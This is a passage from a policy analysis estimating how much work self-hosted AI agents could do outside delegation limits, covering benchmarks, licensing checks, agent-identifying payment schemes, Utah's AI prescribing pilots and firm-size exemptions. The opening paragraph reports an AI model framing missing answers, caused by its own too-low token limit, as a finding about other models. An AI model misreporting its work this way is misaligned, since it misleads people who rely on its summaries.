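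For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the summary could easily have believed it. The test was repeated in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and again none met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

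Epoch is one small organisation with demanding standards for research and graphics, and many firms would accept lower-quality work. Hong and colleagues also excluded a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. They expect agents to reach this level on more tasks, so f is likely to rise in jumps as the agents' work on whole tasks becomes acceptable.

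### Why benchmark scores overstate output

Partial credit is part of the problem, because an estimator who used the average share of criteria met as f would count much work that no client would accept. *AA-Briefcase*, a test from Artificial Analysis, gives models projects that would take several weeks, with thousands of scattered messages, transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

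The people who write benchmark tasks also do some of the work in advance. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of economically valuable digital work and found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. They expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but they don't think high scores would mean that AI could do a whole job. In most offices, someone has to find out what the client wants, notice that a figure is missing and decide when the work is good enough. An agent that needs a person for those steps hasn't taken over the part of the job's value that comes from them.

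How much a half-finished draft should count depends on the kind of limit. If a rule requires human approval, a draft that an employee corrects and signs off may well comply, so it shouldn't count towards f. If a rule caps the share of work delegated, the part the agent did would still count against the cap. The strict completion rate therefore suits an approval rule but gives a low estimate under a cap.

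Test scores can also understate what an agent can do. A firm can run an agent several times on its own machine for little more than the cost of electricity, and in software it can often use automatic tests to find the attempt that works. Better supporting software and larger token budgets also improve results, as the Lyptus results show. Open-weight models have already done some very skilled work. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had the update, at about $1,000 each. But that task has a clear test of success, which most office work lacks.

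### Evidence by kind of work

*GDPval*, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, has the widest coverage of the economy. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) describes about 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP. Expert graders compared an AI model's legal brief, engineering blueprint or nursing care plan with a professional's. The test is most useful for identifying sectors that contain work an agent could attempt. It gives little basis for estimating a completion rate, partly because a grader may prefer an AI model's document that still contains a serious mistake. It also covers mostly digital jobs, as Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out, and is far from representative of the US workforce.

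Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think that choosing benchmark fields by their share of GDP is a mistake. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law, and leaves out government and real estate. This makes sense for tracking the best models, but it would be misleading for estimating f, because the excluded sectors still belong in the denominator. They also observe that AI's impact is very uneven across the economy, which is a good reason to set f separately for each kind of work.

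For design and media work, the Remote Labor Index is the best guide. It uses real freelance projects, such as architecture, video, data analysis and web applications, and human evaluators judge whether the AI's version is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent at the index's launch succeeded on 2.5%. The newer models also had better supporting software, so not all of the improvement came from the models.

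Results for other professional work fall between the extremes. *Agents' Last Exam*, from the University of California, Berkeley, tests agents on assignments from working professionals. Leading agents complete about one in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*.

Routine work on a computer is much easier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%. The gap between open and closed models can also be small on this kind of work. Gjorgjievski (2026), in *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks*, connected both models to 17 office services, such as Gmail and Salesforce, and gave them 47 tasks. Fable 5 solved all of them and GLM-5.2 solved 45. The test is small and comes from a company that sells such connections. It also used online services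 whose operators could see the agent's activity, which would lower u even where f is high.

### Ranges for f in December 2026

The estimator can now subtract the lag from the current date and use closed models' results from that time. For an operator with a server, the lag of four to seven months goes back to between early May and early August 2026. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose over that period from GPT-5.5's 6.3% to Fable 5's 15.8%, so this operator should be able to complete roughly 6% to 16% of such projects. For an operator with one ordinary machine, the lag of ten months goes back to early February, after the index's launch but before GPT-5.5, which suggests 2.5% to 6%.

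The other ranges need more judgement. For routine computer work on a server, the range runs from 25%, a cautious value taken from the harder tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, to 65%, GPT-5.6 Sol's score from July. For long analytical projects, it runs from the 3% in *AA-Briefcase* to the same 25%. For jobs done mainly in person, such as nursing or building, the table applies the routine rate only to paperwork, which is assumed to be a fifth of the paid work. On the Remote Labor Index, the values for a single machine are about 40% of those for a server, and the table applies this ratio to the other rows too. The ratio probably understates what a single machine can do in routine work, where weaker models already do well.

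Each value of f is the share of paid work completed multiplied by the 60% pay share used earlier. An estimate for a real sector should use that sector's own pay share instead of 60%.

| Kind of work | Paid work completed, one machine | f, one machine | Paid work completed, server or cluster | f, server or cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine computer work | 10–26% | 0.06–0.16 | 25–65% | 0.15–0.39 |
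| Long analytical projects | 1–10% | 0.01–0.06 | 3–25% | 0.02–0.15 |
| Design, media and technical drawing | 2.5–6% | 0.02–0.04 | 6–16% | 0.04–0.09 |
| Work done mainly in person | 2–5% | 0.01–0.03 | 5–13% | 0.03–0.08 |

The weakest step is treating the share of test tasks an agent completes as the share of paid work it can do. Agents tend to succeed on the easier tasks, which usually pay less, so the upper values are more doubtful than the lower ones.

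The values also assume that the limit covers all the work the agent could do, as it would for an unregistered agent under a compulsory register. Under a cap on delegation, f also depends on closed models, because a firm can use them legally up to the cap. Suppose closed agents could do 40% of a firm's paid work, a self-hosted agent could do 25%, and the cap is 20%. The firm would gain most by using its legal allowance for the 15% that only closed agents can do, plus another 5%. That leaves 20% for the self-hosted agent, not the 5% found by subtracting the cap from 25%, so f is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. In general, the share of paid work that could move beyond the cap is the smaller of two numbers: what the self-hosted agent can do, and what closed agents can do minus the cap.

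## Scoring sectors by their need for outside services and licences

The ranges for f show how much work a self-hosted agent could do. The next number in the formula, u, is the fraction of that work that reaches its user without an outside check. A bank that transfers $3,000 for a translation learns nothing about how the translator produced it, so the transfer does not count as a check. If any contact with an outsider counted, u would be close to zero in every sector, because almost every business has a bank account.

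A contact should therefore count as a check only if the outsider examines the work, or the person responsible for it, closely enough to discover that an agent did the work or to stop it. This depends on whether the work must go through that contact, what the outsider sees, and whether an agent's work would look different from a person's.

### Six points of contact

Banks and card networks control payments. They see who pays whom, how much and when, and they know the account holder's identity. They can therefore notice a sudden jump in volume or a payment that doesn't fit the stated business, but they can't tell whether a person or an agent wrote the report that a customer paid for. Because banks can close accounts, they are useful for enforcing a limit after someone else has found a breach.

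Licensed signatures come from professionals such as doctors, lawyers, auditors and engineers. Unlike a bank, the signer sees the work itself and has the training to judge it. Auditors come from another firm, but a hospital's doctors and a company's in-house lawyers work for the operator, so their signatures are an outside check only because a licensing body can punish them for misusing them.

Government agencies and courts receive official filings, such as tax returns, company accounts, permit applications and court papers, along with the name of the person who filed them. A tax authority can compare a return with employers' wage reports, but those show income and don't identify who kept the books. If a firm's sales rise while its pay bill falls, its accounts might indirectly suggest that AI agents are doing the work, but a switch to subcontractors would look much the same.

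Online platforms, such as marketplaces, app stores and freelance sites, probably see the most of an account's activity. They can compare the speed, timing and volume of its replies with those of thousands of other accounts, which can show that software is operating it. But many sellers lawfully automate their listings, and a platform is much less likely to be able to tell who made the product.

Carriers, customs officers and building inspectors see physical goods and sites. An inspector who tests a beam learns whether it is strong enough, not who did the calculation. The need for physical work restricts agents, but the values of f for in-person jobs already account for that, so lowering u as well would count the same obstacle twice.

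Finally, a self-hosted agent may need outside data or computing even though its model runs privately. Providers of legal databases, market data and email see the queries and their timing. They can easily spot queries sent at machine speed, but many sell access for automated programs as a normal product. Privacy also limits what an authority could ask of these providers. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring the training of a model.

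At most of these points, outsiders see the result and the responsible person but not the process, so a business can depend on outsiders for every sale without any of them being able to tell who does its work.

### How payment networks identify agents

Card networks have begun to build systems that recognise agents, because agents have started to shop. Visa's *From bot to buyer* says that agents' purchases often match patterns that older fraud systems block, and that merchants struggle to tell a customer's agent from a crawler or a fraudster. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a cryptographic standard that lets merchants recognise agents Visa has approved. In October 2025, Mastercard announced a similar framework that registers and authenticates agents before any transaction (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

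These schemes share a method called Web Bot Auth. The agent signs its requests cryptographically, and the website checks the signature against a public key. Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard is building the method into its Agent Pay scheme and that American Express will use it too.

Payment systems for AI agents are still developing. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely share information about what a customer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is working on a framework for sharing it, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) describes an effort to make the rival protocols work together. Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for agents, in November 2026. PYMNTS's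 *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) covers how Visa verifies agents with payment credentials.

These schemes do little to lower u at present. A valid signature identifies the registered agent that sent a request, but a missing signature doesn't show that a person sent it. The schemes also identify agents that buy things, but most work under a delegation limit would be what an agent does for sale or for its own firm. When a client pays for a set of accounts or a logo, nobody asks the seller to register whatever produced the work.

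Even in shopping, a person often stays involved. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money. If an agent chooses a purchase and a person makes the final click, the payment looks like a human decision, and under an approval rule it may legally be one.

An authority could go further and require merchants to refuse unregistered agents. That would lower u for firms whose agents order stock or book advertising, and officials could use the register to count agents' purchases. The requirement would not affect work such as design or translation.

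### How much work requires a licence

Licensing is the only one of the six points with good national figures. In the United States, 21.6% of employed people (35.3 million of 163.5 million) held a licence in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The agency defines a licence as a legal authority, awarded by government, to work in an occupation. Koumenta and Pagliero's *Occupational Regulation in the European Union* (2019) puts the EU share at about 22%, based on a 2015 survey.

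The share of workers who hold a licence varies widely by occupation. In 2025, 71.3% of American health practitioners held one, as did 59.8% of people in legal occupations and 48.3% of those in education. The share was 17.3% in business and financial operations, 9.8% in arts, design and media, 8.9% in office and administrative support, and 6.4% in computing and mathematics. Licences are uncommon in office and computer jobs, which contain much of the routine computer work that agents do best.

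The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by industry* shows the same concentration for 2024. In education and health services, 43.1% of the 37.1 million workers held a licence. They numbered about 16 million, or 46% of all licence holders nationally. In the information industry, which includes publishing and much of software, 6.9% of workers held one.

Setting u at one minus the licensed share of workers would make it too high in some sectors and too low in others. In financial activities, where 28.2% of workers hold a licence, u would be 0.72. That is too high, because a bank itself needs a licence to operate and its regulators can examine the work of unlicensed staff. In education, u would be too low, because nearly half of the workers hold a licence but hardly anyone outside a school checks lesson plans or the comments teachers write on essays.

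Another problem is that a licence belongs to a person, while u is about work. A nurse needs a licence to give a drug but not to fill in next week's rota, and a paralegal without a licence may draft a document that a lawyer signs. The LMI Institute's *New Data on the Attainment of Certifications and Licenses* also warns that the survey has too few questions to separate licences cleanly from certifications, which private bodies award.

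According to the R Street Institute (2026), more than half of "middle-skills" jobs require a government licence, compared with 20% to 30% of other occupations. These figures count jobs that require a licence, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts workers who say they have one. An estimator can use either source to find the sectors where signatures matter, but has to examine the work itself to set the value of u.

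### Signing work without reading it

A signature shows who is responsible for a piece of work, but not who did the thinking. A lawyer can file a brief that an agent wrote without reading it, and an engineer can approve an agent's drawing without looking at it. If professionals often do this, u in law and medicine is much higher than an estimate based on the licensing figures.

Courts offer the best evidence, because a citation to a nonexistent case is easy to prove false. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI had made up. It contained about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 it contained 1,398. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States,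 according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. Charlotin therefore added about five cases a day, both before and after May.

Most of these cases provide no evidence about professionals, since 28 of the 50 latest decisions that Charlotin listed in early May involved people representing themselves. Lawyers were responsible in 18, and three involved a judge, prosecutor or arbitrator. The database named nobody for the remaining one.

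Those three are especially relevant because judges and arbitrators are supposed to be a check. In *Payne v. The State*, Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having relied on AI material. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

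Specialist software hasn't removed the problem. Some of the lawyers had used the legal research products LexisNexis or CoCounsel. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools.

The objection is right that licensed people sometimes sign what they haven't checked. The cases can't show how often, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write or how many of those a lawyer read properly. A more serious problem is that the cases only capture filings with mistakes. If an agent writes a brief with accurate citations and the lawyer signs it unread, no court has a reason to ask about it. Better models could therefore reduce the number of cases while unread approval became more common.

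A false citation is also weak evidence about the rest of a document, which the lawyer may have written alone. The cases provide no evidence about self-hosting, because every tool Charlotin names in the 50 decisions is a commercial service such as ChatGPT or CoCounsel.

Court filings are also checked unusually closely. The other side pays a lawyer to find mistakes in them, and a judge can look up a citation in minutes. Most contracts, medical notes and engineering calculations have no opponent looking for mistakes, so it would be harder to detect that someone had approved them without reading them.

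Signatures still have an effect, because signers can lose money or their right to practise. Monetary penalties in the American cases among those 50 ranged from $1,000 to $17,200, and many other cases ended with a warning. This threat mainly affects n, by making professionals less willing to approve an agent's work. It also gives them a reason to check the parts that could embarrass them. A new court rule quoted by UNC Law Library requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, but a lawyer can comply with it fully and still delegate the whole brief.

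Under an approval rule, signing unread is a breach only if the rule demands a real review, and outsiders will seldom discover it.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has deliberately opened some licensed work to AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office and the relevant regulator can together waive a state rule for one company and one product. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice.

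The first prescribing pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, physicians review renewals shortly afterwards, and in the third, they check a random sample.

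In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying physicians were still reviewing every decision, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

A second company, Nolla Health, may go further and issue new prescriptions, but only for topical acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes on its own for 500 patients, with daily reviews after the fact, and later with weekly reviews of a sample. The state describes stricter terms, under which two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first, and physicians and the AI must reach at least 95% agreement before reviews move to after the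 fact. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports that the three pilots Utah added that autumn could eventually provide medications and care plans without human review.

Federal law is less settled, and Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA review before the pilot began.

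The pilots provide rare evidence of how reviewers handle an AI's work. In the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The physicians therefore weren't simply approving everything, but the sample was small, and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians, who knew the state would read it. Physicians may review renewals less carefully when nobody is monitoring them.

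Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that "the AI is still doing all the work" even when a physician approves every renewal. The pharmacist can't see this from the prescription, because every authorised pilot issues prescriptions under a supervising physician's licence, whether the physician reviews them beforehand, afterwards or only in a sample. The state knows how much the companies delegate from the monthly reports they agreed to file in exchange for permission.

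A lawful route of this kind lowers f in the formula, because work that the law lets an agent do isn't beyond the limit. It may also lower n, because a cheap legal service leaves less reason to use an illegal one. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The lawful route doesn't change u for anyone else, because an agreement covers one named company and gives no rights to a clinic that runs its own model.

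### Scores for eleven activities

Work often passes through several of the six points, so the estimator needs the share that meets at least one real check. Adding up the shares for each point would count some work twice. In legal work, suppose lawyers sign 70% of what an agent could do, by value, and courts and registries receive 30%. If 20% goes through both, the share that meets at least one check is 70% + 30% − 20% = 80%, so u is 0.2.

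If lawyers sign without reading, their signatures no longer count as checks, which leaves only the 30% of work that goes to courts and registries. If judges and opposing lawyers look closely at two-thirds of that, they check 20% of the total, and u rises to 0.8.

The table applies the same reasoning to eleven activities. The low value is for a case where signers read what they sign and platforms, clients and agencies look for signs of an agent. The high value is for a case where signers approve work unread and most outsiders look only at the account or the finished result, while those with strong reasons to look closely, such as bank supervisors, still do. All the values are judgements, since no survey measures u. They apply only to work an agent could do, so the construction row covers estimates, schedules and drawings but not bricklaying.

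| Activity | Main outside contacts | Need for outside services | u, low | u, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal management decisions | Few, apart from complaints by affected staff | Very low | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Software | Payments, app stores, clients' security reviews | Low | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Design and translation | Payments, freelance sites, certified translators | Low | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Research | Journals, patent offices, ethics boards, data suppliers | Low | 0.65 | 0.95 |
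| Bookkeeping | Tax filings, auditors, bank data | Medium | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Construction (office work) | Permits, engineers' signatures, inspectors | Medium | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Own-account trading | Brokers, exchanges, market data | High | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Online retail | Marketplaces, card networks, carriers | High | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Legal work | Lawyers' signatures, courts, legal databases | Medium | 0.20 | 0.80 |
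| Health care | Prescribers, pharmacies, insurers | High | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Banking and insurance | Supervisors, auditors, payment systems | Very high | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Banking and insurance depend most on outside services and licences. A firm can't take deposits or sell policies without a licence, and its regulator can ask years later how it reached a decision. Health care comes next, because insurers and pharmacies handle much of what a clinic produces and have their own reasons to question it.

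Internal management decisions are at the low end of the scale. An agent can set budgets, choose suppliers or rank projects entirely on private hardware, and only the firm's staff see the result. The same is true of research a company keeps to itself and software it writes for its own use. Software, design and translation for clients need little more than a way to deliver the work and receive payment.

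Online retail and own-account trading show why a high need for outsiders doesn't guarantee a low u. A trader can run an agent at home, but every order goes through a broker, who could refuse it. The broker sees the orders but not the reasoning behind them, and much ordinary trading already comes from programs. A marketplace is in the same position when an agent chooses a shop's prices and stock. Brokers and marketplaces could quickly cut off an operator if an authority identified the operator to them.

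Some rows need care when the estimator combines them with v. Internal management isn't a separate sector in the national accounts, because most of it happens inside firms that the accounts classify by what they sell. The estimator has to subtract it from each sector before giving it its own row, and do the same for in-house research. Own-account trading adds little to the total however high its u is, because value added in the national accounts excludes gains from changes in asset prices.

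Health care is better scored as two rows than one. Scheduling and general correspondence are routine computer work with a high f and few outside checks, while diagnosis and prescribing have more checks and a lower f. A single average would hide this difference and make the estimate too low.

The gap between the two values of u shows how much u depends on whether checks work as intended. The high value is about a third larger than the low one for software, four times as large for legal work, and eight times as large for banking and insurance. If legal work has the same f as long analytical projects on a server (0.02 to 0.15), then f × u ranges from 0.004 to 0.12. Uncertainty about what agents can do accounts for a factor of 7.5 in that range, and uncertainty about checks for a factor of four.

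Better models will keep changing the first factor, but a regulator could measure much of the second directly. It could insert known errors into documents awaiting signature and count how many the signers catch, with safeguards to remove the errors afterwards.

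## Adjusting for firm size

Firm size affects f, u and n, and not always in the same direction. Large firms can afford hardware that runs better models, which raises f. They also do more of their own legal, accounting and software work, so fewer outsiders see it, which raises u. Small firms are harder to inspect, which raises n. But lawmakers often exempt small firms, and an exemption sets f to zero because work that the law allows isn't beyond the limit.

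### Hardware and inspection

The chips in an eight-chip server cost at least $160,000. The table compares that price with the payroll of an average US employer in each size class, using 2019 figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Size Standards* (2022).

| Employees | Number of firms | Share of all payroll | Average payroll per firm | Price of server chips as a share of a year's payroll |
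|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.56 million | 3.9% | $80,000 | 201% |
| 5–9 | 960,000 | 3.6% | $268,000 | 60% |
| 10–19 | 609,000 | 4.8% | $571,000 | 28% |
| 20–99 | 533,000 | 13.3% | $1.8 million | 9% |
| 100–499 | 92,000 | 14.0% | $10.9 million | 1.5% |
| 500 or more | 20,000 | 60.4% | $216 million | 0.07% |

A firm with three employees won't spend two years' payroll on chips, so it will run whatever fits on a graphics card or a laptop. A firm with 300 employees could buy the server out of an ordinary equipment budget. The dividing line is probably between 20 and 99 employees, where the purchase makes sense if an agent can do a good part of the firm's work.

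Small firms are more likely to escape inspection because there are so many of them. An authority that could make 50,000 visits a year could visit each of the roughly 21,000 US firms with 500 or more employees twice a year. Visiting each of the 6.4 million smaller employers once would take it about 127 years, not counting the self-employed. The real gap is narrower because an inspector needs far longer to check a bank than a café, but no plausible budget would close it.

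Small firms may also have more reason to skip a registration requirement. According to *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, small businesses earn $265 for every dollar that federal paperwork costs them, while large businesses earn $572. The paperwork therefore costs small firms more than twice as much per dollar of revenue. The Office of Advocacy exists to speak for small businesses, but one would expect a difference in this direction when every firm has to fill in the same form.

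Large firms have more work that outsiders don't see. Internal management decisions had the highest u of the eleven activities scored earlier. National statistics put head offices and holding companies in a separate sector, and firms with fewer than 500 employees account for only 7.8% of that sector's payroll. Small firms are also more likely to use an outside bookkeeper, who sees their accounts.

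In official figures, AI use does not rise steadily with firm size. In the Census Bureau survey that the SBA Office of Advocacy cites, 11.4% of businesses with more than 250 employees and 8.2% of those with fewer than five used AI between September 2024 and August 2025. The figure for all businesses was 7.6%, so firms in between must have used it less than the smallest ones did. These numbers are more than a year old and count any use of AI, most of which was probably of online services. They are some help in guessing which firms are used to delegating work to AI, but almost no help in guessing which firms could host it themselves.

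### How much output belongs to small firms

The formula needs each size class's share of value added, but no current US source provides it, so an estimator has to use a proxy. According to BEA's *Small Business* (2026), the country has no consistent and comprehensive measure of small business activity, and in February 2026 the agency announced that it would stop regularly producing its experimental estimates.

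Payroll is a better weight than employment. In the SBA Office of Advocacy's *2025 Small Business Profile*, which uses 2022 data, firms with fewer than 500 employees have 45.9% of private-sector employees but 38.7% of payroll. Their average pay works out to about $56,000 per employee, compared with about $75,000 in larger firms. Pay is a rough guide to what an employee's work is worth, so weighting by employment would give small firms about seven percentage points too much weight. Payroll also fits how the ranges for f were calculated, by multiplying the share of paid work an agent can do by pay's share of value added.

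The Office of Advocacy's direct estimate of small firms' share of GDP is 43.5%, but it is old, based on a study of 1998 to 2014. Highfill and Strassner (2017) report in *Experimental Estimates of Wages and Gross Output by Business Size and Industry* that the study found the share falling slowly after 2002. The 43.5% figure is still higher than small firms' share of payroll, probably in part because payroll leaves out the profits that many small owners live on. The true share of value added may well lie between the two.

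A single cut at 500 employees is too coarse for this purpose because it puts a two-person design studio in the same class as a 400-person manufacturer with an IT department and perhaps its own lawyer. Firms with fewer than 20 employees accounted for 88.8% of US employers in 2019, but only 15.7% of employment and 12.3% of payroll. The class above the cut is just as mixed. Georgi, Morrow and Highfill (2021) found in *Updated and Expanded Small Business Statistics* that companies with 5,000 or more employees paid 38.4% of private-sector wages in 2017.

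Highfill and Strassner's wage estimates can be split at a firm size of 20 employees in each sector, but the latest year they cover is 2012. The table's last column uses these estimates, and the other two use the Office of Advocacy's profile.

| Sector | Employment in firms under 500, 2022 | Payroll in firms under 500, 2022 | Wages in firms under 20, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 80.7% | 75.7% | 31% |
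| Professional and technical services | 55.4% | 47.7% | 21% |
| Health care and social assistance | 43.7% | 35.8% | 14% |
| Finance and insurance | 27.5% | 23.6% | 8% |
| Information | 26.8% | 18.3% | 5% |
| All sectors | 45.9% | 38.7% | 15% |

Small firms have their largest share in construction, where an agent can do only the office work. In finance and information, where most of the work happens on a computer, large firms pay more than three-quarters of the wages. An argument that self-hosted agents would spread mainly through small businesses therefore depends on professional services, the only sector in the table with both a lot of computer work and a lot of small firms.

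The 2012 column is probably a little high for today. By the same wage estimates, firms with fewer than 500 employees accounted for 53% of pay in professional services in 2012 and 47.7% in 2022. An estimator can replace the column with newer figures from the Census Bureau's *2022 SUSB Annual Data Tables by Establishment Industry* (2025), which break down payroll and receipts by industry and firm size.

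The estimator also has to check whether a source classifies companies or workplaces. *First Quarter Wages and Employment by Industry for Small Businesses* (Highfill and Cao, 2022) reports that in 2017, workplaces with fewer than 100 employees paid 48.6% of wages, while companies of that size paid only 28.4%. The company is usually the right unit for f and n, because a coffee chain, for example, can buy a server and run agents for all its branches, even though each branch is a small workplace. Workplace counts matter mainly for estimating how many sites an inspector would have to visit.

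### Businesses without employees

Payroll figures exclude people who work alone. The Census Bureau counted 29.8 million US businesses without employees in 2022, with $1.7 trillion in receipts. In 2023 it counted 30.4 million, with nearly $1.8 trillion.

The Census Bureau (2026) reports that the 2023 receipts were equal to 6.4% of GDP. That ratio shouldn't go into the formula as v, because receipts are a form of revenue and, unlike value added, include the cost of what a business buys in, such as an online seller's stock or a courier's fuel. The Congressional Research Service makes a like-for-like comparison with the receipts of all businesses and finds a share of less than 4%.

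Value added could be closer to either figure, depending on how much these businesses buy from other firms. If those purchases took 40% of receipts, the remaining $1.1 trillion or so would be about 3.8% of GDP. A consultant spends much less than 40% of receipts on such purchases and a market trader much more, so a serious estimate would set the percentage separately for each sector.

The value of f also depends on the sector. Professional and technical services have 4.0 million of these businesses, more than any other sector, and a self-hosted agent could do some of their work on a single graphics card. But 3.9 million are in transport and warehousing, where much of the work is driving, and 2.9 million are in construction. Many of the businesses are also very small. Average receipts are below $60,000, and the business may not be the owner's main source of income.

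Working alone could raise or lower n. These businesses have no staff who could report a breach, and 86.7% of them are sole proprietorships, whose income is already hard for tax authorities to verify. However, under an approval rule the owner is the human who approves, so a freelancer who reads each piece of work before sending it to the client may already comply.

### Exemptions and thresholds

Lawmakers could exempt small firms from a delegation limit, and some AI laws already apply only to large companies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes two laws on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under both, only "large frontier developers" have duties such as reporting quarterly on the risks of internal use. Those duties are for firms that build models, so they don't apply to an ordinary firm that downloads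 one.

Exempting small firms from a limit can reduce the estimate considerably. The SBA defines a small business separately for each of more than 1,000 industries, and about 97% of US employers qualify, with roughly 30% of receipts. If a limit exempted those firms, the estimate would exclude all of their agents' work. An exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees would be narrower but still substantial. In Oregon, such firms paid 34% of private-sector wages in early 2025, according to figures in *A Snapshot of Oregon Firms by Size Class, 2025*. The national share is presumably lower, since firms with fewer than 100 employees paid 25.6% of US payroll in 2019.

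Firms also tend to push for wider exemptions. When the SBA proposed its first size standards in 1956, several industries complained that the standards excluded too many firms, and the agency relaxed them before they took effect.

Firms respond to size thresholds by staying under them. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found this in France, where a number of rules start to apply at 50 employees. The effect could be stronger with a delegation limit, because delegation itself reduces headcount. Suppose the limit applies from 50 employees, and a firm with 60 hands the work of 15 of them to agents. If it lets those 15 go, it has 45 employees and the limit no longer applies. Unlike the French firms, which had to give up growth to stay small, this firm keeps its output and escapes the limit by delegating more work to agents, which is what the limit was meant to restrain.

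Rules for measuring size can reduce the problem. The SBA uses receipts in about half of its industries, and a firm's receipts don't fall when software replaces its staff. For manufacturers, it averages employment over 24 months. Under that method, the firm in the example would stay covered for 16 months after cutting its staff. The SBA also generally counts affiliated businesses together, which makes it harder for an owner to split one firm of 60 into two of 30.

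A covered firm can also lawfully buy the work from an exempt one. A law firm with 200 staff could send its document review to a company of five people that runs agents all day. This outsourcing doesn't belong in the expected share, because it doesn't break the limit, and it should lower n for the law firm, which no longer needs to take the risk. But it would defeat much of the limit's purpose, so the estimator should report it on a separate line. Fixing v in a base year helps here too, because otherwise the work would seem to move from a large firm to a small one, and the size shares would change for reasons unrelated to evasion.

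### AI used inside large companies

Kwon and Casper give reasons to doubt that large firms comply just because officials can find them. They compared how SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, and a proposed US federal law treat systems that a developer uses only within its own organisation. They found three gaps, each of which could easily recur in a delegation limit.

Coverage of internal use is often unclear. The proposed federal law forbids developers to deploy a system that doesn't comply, but defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban doesn't apply to systems kept in-house. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but don't define "extensively". The EU's act has the broadest wording, since it covers systems put into service for a firm's "own use". Under a delegation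 limit with similar ambiguities, a company could run an agent for a year and classify the work as a trial. Whether that work counts towards f would depend on how a court read the definition.

The second gap is that internal systems change gradually, while the rules are written for distinct releases. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers submit quarterly summaries and decide which modifications are large enough to disclose. An agent that takes over one more task each week could be doing most of a department's work by the end of the year without ever triggering a report. This would matter most under a cap, because a cap applies to the total.

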